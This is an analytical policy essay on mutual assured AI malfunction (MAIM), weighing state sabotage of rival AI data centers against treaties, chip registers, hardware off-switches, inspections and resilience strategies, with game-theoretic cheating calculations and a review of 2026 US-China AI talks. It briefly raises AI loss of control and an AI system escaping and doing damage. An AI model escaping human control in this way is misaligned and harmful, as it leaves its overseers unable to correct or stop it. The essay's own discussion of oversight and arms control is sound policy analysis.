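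Russia could secretly damage an American data center and leave evidence pointing to China, which could delay American AI development and provoke the United States into attacking China. American investigators might eventually discover the deception, but a government that already expects Chinese sabotage would find the false evidence persuasive. MAIM depends on both states knowing that each may sabotage the other, and this shared knowledge could make it easier for a third state to provoke a conflict between them.

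A declining nuclear power could also become more dangerous by trying to protect itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, with the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A Russian government that feared an AI-assisted first strike might rely more on such a system, which would make accidents during an American–Chinese crisis more dangerous.

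Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an intelligence recursion would alarm even America's allies, because a loss of control in the United States would threaten them too. Allies are much less likely to attack American data centers, but some could apply pressure through the supply chain. For example, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips is Dutch.

Taiwan is in a more dangerous position, since it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that an AI race will make a crisis there more likely to become a war. To slow American AI without attacking the United States, China could blockade Taiwan and cut off those chips, but it would risk the war that both countries have spent decades preparing for.

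## Backing a US–China agreement with sabotage, or relying on resilience

Sabotage would be easier to use well if it enforced an agreement. Without one, Beijing has to guess which American project is a bid for superintelligence, decide by itself when to attack, and hope that Washington understands why. An agreement could define in advance what counts as a breach. The threat of sabotage could in turn provide a way to stop a cheating party without ending the agreement, which arms control usually lacks.

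### A breach and a way back

Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare every AI cluster above a certain size, and not to let any AI system direct its own research there. Each would watch the other with satellites, spies and perhaps some inspectors. China then finds an undeclared cluster in Nevada. It privately asks for an explanation and sets a deadline. If no good explanation arrives, Chinese hackers shut down the cluster's cooling for a day, and Beijing tells Washington privately that it was responsible and what would make it stop. Later attacks on the same site last longer, and they end when inspectors confirm that the operator has moved the chips to permitted work.

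A state that punishes a breach with sabotage has to admit the attack, or the victim can't connect the two. The most deniable attacks, which are also the most believable threats, are therefore the least useful for enforcing an agreement. Admitting an attack, even privately, also makes retaliation more likely.

Neither government seems likely to sign a text that authorizes foreign hackers to attack its companies. They might more plausibly promise not to interfere with declared sites, without mentioning undeclared ones. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, each side made a broadly similar promise not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance.

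This would give companies a reason to declare their sites and reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, Chinese analysts watched twenty American projects, one of which was a bid, and only 32% of their alarms were right. If inspectors had cleared fifteen of the nineteen harmless projects, an alarm about one of the other five would have a 69% chance of being right.

One breach of the ABM Treaty also ended in compliance without any sabotage. In 1983, American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 they admitted that it broke the treaty, and they later dismantled it. The United States could safely wait six years for that admission because one unfinished radar didn't change the nuclear balance, but it could hardly wait that long for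 an explanation of a suspected intelligence recursion.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think that an AI agreement could recover from a breach if the side that cheated hadn't gained too large a lead. That side could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to rebuild trust. But they warn that if inspectors find one secret data center, the other side will wonder how many more the inspectors have missed.

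### Fast and slow detection

Aarne and Petrie study the flexHEG, a proposed security processor that manufacturers would build into AI chips. It could let outsiders verify what a chip had been doing, or stop the chip from doing forbidden work. They built a small model of cheating to find out when an agreement based on such chips would hold, and the model also applies to other kinds of agreement.

Two states have an agreement, and keeping it is worth 1 to each. Either can cheat in secret. Once the other side finds out, it abandons the agreement as well and both race. The outcome depends on three quantities:

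- $U(W)$ is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.
- $P(\text{doom})$ is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both.
- $P(W \mid D)$ is the chance that the state that cheated first goes on to win, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state therefore keeps the agreement if

$U(W) \times (1 - P(\text{doom})) \times P(W \mid D) < 1$.

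Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for $U(W)$. A state that valued territory and resources without limit might put it between 2 and 10, and one that was content with what it had would put it near 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest at least 10% for $P(\text{doom})$, partly because the median respondent in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey estimate included futures in which states coordinate, so the risk from an uncontrolled race should be higher. With these values, a state will cheat only if doing so gives it more than a 74% chance of winning.

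Suppose inspectors discover the cheating within weeks, when the cheating state has only a small head start and a 55% chance of winning the race that follows. Cheating is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.74, so the state does better by keeping the agreement. If the cheating goes unnoticed for a year and the chance of winning rises to 80%, cheating is worth 1.08, so the state cheats.

The table repeats the calculation for governments that want victory more. Its last column adds sabotage, which the original model leaves out. This column assumes that successful sabotage ends the breach and returns both states to the agreement, with the cheating state worse off by 0.25, the same loss used earlier for a failed bid.

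| $U(W)$ | Value of cheating, fast detection | Value of cheating, slow detection | Success rate sabotage needs if detection is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 1.08 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.44 | 64% |
| 6 | 2.97 | 4.32 | 93% |

In the first row, the 42% sabotage success rate from the earlier calculation would be enough to hold the agreement together, even though it was far too low to deter a determined bid. The agreement already removes most of the temptation, so sabotage only has to offset the rest.

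The last row shows a government that believes the first to AGI wins. Fast detection doesn't restrain it, because even if its rival discovered the cheating at once, the result would be an even race, which this government values at 2.7 and prefers to the agreement. Better monitoring can lower the cheater's chance of winning toward 50% but not below. Sabotage could lower it further, but even with fast detection, sabotage would need to succeed 89% of the time to restrain this government.

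Fear of catastrophe might restrain such a government, though less easily than Aarne and Petrie suggest. They write that cooperation is stable, however slow detection is, once $P(\text{doom})$ exceeds $1/U(W)$, but their own inequality gives a threshold of $1 - 1/U(W)$. If winning is worth 6, the chance of catastrophe must exceed 83%, not 17%.

The model also makes the agreement look stronger than it may be, because it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, in which case a state that cheats risks less than it does in the model.

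A state also has to want to enter the agreement. A leader with an 80% chance of winning is in the same position as a state that has cheated unnoticed for a year. The laggard could offer concessions that make the agreement worth more to the leader. With $U(W)$ at 1.5, those concessions would have to raise the agreement's value by only 8%. With $U(W)$ at 6, they would have to more than quadruple it, and it is hard to think of anything either country could offer the other on that scale.

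Sabotage may help most with small breaches. In the original model, the only punishment for cheating is a race, which hurts the victim too. With $U(W)$ at 1.5, the victim expects about 0.61 from the race even if it detects the breach quickly, compared with 1 under the agreement. It might therefore prefer to overlook a minor violation, and a rival that expects this will commit one. A limited attack on the offending site would give the victim an alternative to ignoring the breach or ending the agreement.

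### Staying vulnerable on purpose

Sabotage can enforce an agreement only if both countries' projects stay open to attack. Governments rarely agree to this, but under the ABM Treaty the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left almost all of their people exposed to nuclear attack. The treaty limited each country to two missile-defense sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site.

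Limits on missile defense were easier to accept than leaving AI projects exposed would be. Missile defense needed radars as large as buildings, which took years to construct and had few other uses, so each side could see whether the other was complying. Protection for an AI project consists largely of software updates, staff vetting and locked doors, which every company needs against ordinary criminals. A government can show a rival the protections it has added, but it can't easily prove that it has no hidden ones.

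The ABM Treaty also left cities exposed but missiles safe in submarines and silos, so each side could be sure of retaliating. An understanding about AI would leave exposed what each government most wanted to keep. A government that believes the first to AGI wins would want to quietly improve its own security while its rival honored the understanding.

The treaty lasted thirty years. The United States gave the required six months' notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. President George W. Bush said it was leaving because the treaty stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states", which usually meant countries such as North Korea and Iran. Russia called the decision a mistake and abandoned a separate arms treaty, START II, the day after the withdrawal took effect. It later developed missiles meant to evade American defenses. No immediate crisis followed,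 because the planned defenses were far too small to stop Russia's arsenal.

Mutual vulnerability between two powers thus broke down largely because one of them worried about a third party. AI projects already face pressure to defend against third parties. The UAE is considering protecting its data centers because of Iran, and American labs have to worry about terrorists and thieves. The ABM Treaty could allow a small defense by capping the number of interceptors, but an AI equivalent would have to keep adjusting the permitted level of security as hacking tools improved.

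### A shared off-switch

Governments could get much of the same vulnerability without break-ins if each could switch off the other's AI chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a version of this, although they don't present it as MAIM. In their design, chips would run large jobs only under a current set of rules, which would expire unless a group of approvers signed an extension. If every approver had to sign, any one of them could halt the whole industry by refusing.

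This could be a serious flaw, because an approver could use its veto as leverage over everyone else. But Aarne and Petrie suggest that it might also be desirable, since AI development could then proceed only while all the major powers consented. They would limit that leverage by applying the veto only to chips that do AI research. Chips that serve hospitals or ordinary customers could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules.

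A switch has large advantages over sabotage. It requires no secret access to a rival's network, nobody can blame a stoppage on the wrong country, and the approvers can reverse a stoppage in a day. Developers could protect their models from theft as well as they liked. A government that refused to sign would stop its own country's research too, so it would have less reason to use the switch just to gain an advantage.

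Both governments would have to trust the chip, which is difficult. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. One remedy is to put two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device whenever they disagree. Inspectors would also test finished devices at random. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one device from a batch of 1,000 doctored ones.

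A more basic problem is that building the rules into hardware prevents most cheating but makes successful cheating more valuable. A state that found a flaw in the design might free huge numbers of its chips at once while its rival's chips stayed restricted. In the model, $P(W \mid D)$ would be high. Agreements that rely on monitoring alone leave both sides with large stocks of unrestricted chips, so detection is quick and a cheater gains little advantage. But if such an agreement fails, each side can immediately turn those chips to forbidden work.

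The technology isn't ready either. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it might take "several years" to develop, and the chips companies have already installed don't have it. For at least the next few years, the two countries would have to rely on sabotage as an off-switch.

### What inspectors would learn

Inspection creates a problem familiar from other kinds of arms control. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to make the inspected state less safe. If less intrusive monitoring would miss cheating, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would gain from fewer weapons.

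UN inspectors searching Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s had to visit military and security sites, and Iraqi officials complained that the inspections helped the United States prepare attacks. American newspapers later reported that US intelligence had used the inspection system to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. Even a government with no banned weapons could therefore have had good reason to keep inspectors out.

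An inspector who checks whether a data center is training a forbidden model might learn where its power and cooling come from, which networks it uses and who works there. A rival state could use the same information to disable the data center. Under MAIM, this is partly intended, because it makes the rival's threat of sabotage more believable. But the information would also be useful to the rival at the start of a war over Taiwan.

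Inspection methods that reveal less would also help. A chip that reported only whether a job had followed the rules would reveal little about the model or the building. Simpler methods, such as counting chips and measuring electricity use, could handle part of the inspection without anyone reading code.

These methods work only at sites that inspectors know about. Patell and Guest observe that a rival would need to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no others. To rule out others, it might have to track a large share of the other country's computing power. Some contributors to Perry World House and RAND's collection on the AGI race consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI, and the difficulty of this tracking is one reason to take their doubts seriously. They suggest alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from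 civilian applications.

### Red lines at chips and computing power

In an essay for MIRI, Abecassis doubts that anyone could monitor a red line at intelligence recursion and would draw the line much earlier, at the chips or computing power that a state assembles. The main advantage is that rivals would have more time to respond. If a large data center takes 18 months to build and satellites reveal it after six, a rival has a year to ask questions before anyone trains a model there. It is also easier to determine whether a building full of chips is on an agreed register than whether AI systems are directing their own research.

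The register Aarne and Petrie describe would list chip factories, powerful AI chips and the data centers that hold them, and officials would track each chip from the factory onward. National intelligence agencies would look for secret stockpiles. Some people would still get hold of small amounts of unregistered computing power, but probably not enough to train the most capable models. Better algorithms would gradually make small clusters more dangerous, so governments would have to keep renegotiating the threshold.

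An early red line also changes which threats are believable. Suppose there is only a one-in-five chance that an unregistered cluster would lead to a winning bid. If an attack would work 60% of the time and losing would do 8 units of harm, the attack would prevent 0.96 units of expected harm. That justifies a brief cyberattack if the expected harm from escalation is only 0.5, but not an attack where it is 2, the figure used in the earlier calculations. Early red lines therefore fit the mild steps on the escalation ladder, and they leave time to repeat them.

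States would have to give up more under this approach. Dangerous projects and customer service use the same chips, so a low threshold would restrict both. This strengthens Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's objection that a state loses about as much by halting as it would from sabotage. The approach also does not change the belief that the winner takes all. A government that held this belief would still want to cheat, but would have to start sooner and stay hidden for longer.

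### Making a lost race survivable

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy starts from the same expectation that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, but it doesn't try to stop anyone from getting there first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be able to survive the transition, whoever leads it, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They draw inspiration from the developments that stabilized the nuclear standoff during the Cold War, and say explicitly that their strategy neither aims to win the race nor restricts its pace.

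If Rideout worked, it would weaken the belief that the winner takes all by making it less true. It would reduce both the hope of victory and the fear of defeat more directly than any other design. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the winner received 100 and the loser 20, and a lone cheat's expected advantage was 16, more than the shared cost of 10. If resilience lets the loser keep 50 and a winner who can't dominate anyone gains only 80, the advantage falls to 6, below the cost, and mutual patience becomes stable as long as each side trusts the other to be patient.

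A country can also start building resilience without the other's permission, which is a large practical advantage over anything that requires a treaty. If the United States becomes harder to dominate, it has less to fear from a Chinese victory, and China has less to gain from one.

However, the strategy depends on defense keeping up. It is most convincing if the leader is months ahead and new weapons take years to build. If an intelligence recursion gave the leader a decade's progress in a year, the laggard would have to counter weapons it hadn't imagined. Rideout also does less about loss of control. Strong cybersecurity and backup systems would limit the damage an escaped AI system could do, but because rideout doesn't slow AI development, it doesn't make an escape less likely.

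### Promising not to attack

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", combines resilience with a formal commitment by the United States and China not to preempt each other's AI progress. The two countries would also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare the whole of society to keep functioning during disruptions.

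Mazarr recognizes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, so he wants promises as a baseline for further measures. The real protection would come from resilience and the ability to retaliate, so that nobody could expect to get away with an attack made possible by superintelligence.

He argues that the winner-take-all belief is mistaken. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he thinks leaders will see that no rival is about to become all-powerful, and that this will calm them. If he is right, neither country has much reason to sabotage the other. If he is wrong, keeping a promise not to attack would mean letting a rival gain a decisive advantage, and a government that expected this would probably break the promise.

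The investment he recommends could also alarm China. Washington might describe its spending as an effort to avoid falling behind, but a Chinese analyst looking at the same data centers could easily conclude that the United States was trying to win.

### Promising not to abuse a lead

Patell and Guest accept that one country may get far ahead, and ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use such a lead to destroy them.

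They identify two difficulties. The "power shift" problem is that a country with overwhelming power may not care about penalties that matter to it today. The "type shift" problem is that governments and the people in them change. China might believe that today's US president means well but still worry about the next one, or about how dominance would change the current one.

These difficulties rule out some familiar ways of showing good faith. Countries often demonstrate sincerity by making a sacrifice up front, but here that proves nothing. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to any American government, and dominating China afterward is worth another 80 to an aggressive one. A peaceful government would sacrifice up to 20 to reassure China. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 100, because reassuring China would both avoid the war and give it time to win.

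A penalty that the United States would face only if it broke its word is more promising. A president who broke a public promise, for example, would lose credibility. Congress could add to the penalty by requiring consultation before any first strike and by limiting the secrecy around weapons that AI helps to design. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

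Their more speculative proposals put something valuable at risk. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To avoid this, the United States would have to strike the rival and recover the chips at the same moment. In the example above, the chips would have to be worth more than 80 to an aggressive government, which may be impossible if AGI makes it so rich that today's chips seem trivial.

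This is a more controlled form of deliberate vulnerability than MAIM. The United States would choose what to expose, everyone would know where it was, and an attack on it could take place outside US territory. The attack would also come only if the United States used a lead, so the country would remain free to acquire one. That freedom makes the arrangement more attractive to a government that wants to win, but less reassuring to a rival that fears an accident.

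Patell and Guest also consider guarantees built into the technology, such as AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They acknowledge that developers can't yet make models refuse requests reliably, and that a harmless-looking scientific model might still help to invent a weapon. But the guarantees don't have to work perfectly, because a rival that already doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible may need only a little reassurance to decide against war.

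### Where resilience and vulnerability conflict

MAIM and its alternatives require states to treat their AI projects in incompatible ways.

| Design | How to treat AI projects | Effect on winner-take-all belief |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Leave them exposed | Leaves the prize intact but makes a bid likely to fail |
| Abecassis's early red lines | Keep their chips countable | Leaves the belief alone and aims to catch a bid sooner |
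| Frelinger and Mueller | Make them resilient | Makes defeat survivable and victory less valuable |
| Mazarr | Harden, hide and disperse them | Denies that one moment will decide the race |
| Patell and Guest | Possibly place some chips under foreign control | Accepts that a lead may be decisive, but promises not to abuse it |

MAIM conflicts most sharply with Mazarr's proposal to hide and disperse AI facilities so that nobody can strike them preemptively. Under MAIM, this would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Either policy could be reasonable if both countries followed it, but combining them would be dangerous. If Beijing believed in MAIM while Washington hid and dispersed its facilities, Washington could provoke the attack it was trying to prevent.

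Governments could avoid part of the conflict between sabotage and resilience by choosing what to protect. In principle, a country could protect its nuclear arsenal, hospitals and city power grids, which would make defeat less terrible, and leave its most advanced AI projects open to sabotage. This would be politically awkward, because a president would have to explain to Congress why the country's most valuable data centers were among its least protected.

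Even this division doesn't remove the tension, because a state that fears defeat less is also less willing to fight to prevent it. In the earlier calculation, losing the race did 8 units of harm and escalation did 2, so a state would attack if sabotage had more than a 25% chance of working. If resilience cut the harm from losing to 2, the state wouldn't attack even if sabotage were certain to work. The threat of sabotage would disappear, along with most of the reason for it. That would be an improvement if domination were the only danger. But if a reckless project might also lose control of its AI, two resilient states might let each other continue with projects that both should have stopped.

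The order of the changes matters too. If the United States protected its projects first, it could sabotage China's without fearing the same in return and could make a bid in relative safety. Protecting society first, or protecting both countries' projects at the same pace, would be less alarming, but matching the pace requires the kind of agreement that the two countries don't yet have.

The United States and China might combine some of these ideas by promising not to interfere with each other's declared sites. Those sites could have strong security and Mazarr's assurance against attack, while secret sites would have no such assurance. Inspections would still have to be good enough to show that declared sites were keeping to the rules, because sabotage might no longer be able to stop a well-defended site that broke them.

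### Where the talks stand

Diplomacy between Washington and Beijing is much more modest than any of these designs. The first official AI dialogue was in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel didn't continue after the change of administration in Washington, a small example of the type shift problem.

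Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again, and in September they announced the dialogue and the incident channel described earlier. The American name for the dialogue, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", refers to AI in general, because that is how the Trump administration uses "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement simply calls it an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are otherwise almost identical. In them, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but the quoted passages set no limits on AI development. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

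In November, before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to share methods for testing AI and to set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Shared testing methods could eventually help the two countries agree on what counts as a dangerous model, and therefore on a red line. A country enforcing that line could use the alert channel to ask for an explanation before any sabotage. But neither measure sets a limit that sabotage could enforce.

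The summit between Trump and Xi didn't produce such an agreement. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The leaders did agree on human involvement in military decisions, but neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and a country could honor that agreement completely while racing to build superintelligence.

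Neither government appears to have publicly endorsed MAIM or anything like it. Bessent instead told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. That same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. The administration hasn't offered to ease the restrictions in return for China complying with any limit.

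Chinese analysts also seem to have said little in public about MAIM itself. Those who write about talks with Washington tend to recommend narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on testing and joint exercises on AI risks. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue. Some Chinese scholars also worry that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. That worry counts against a policy under which both countries would expect deliberate attacks.

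Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs appear to be the main unfinished business.
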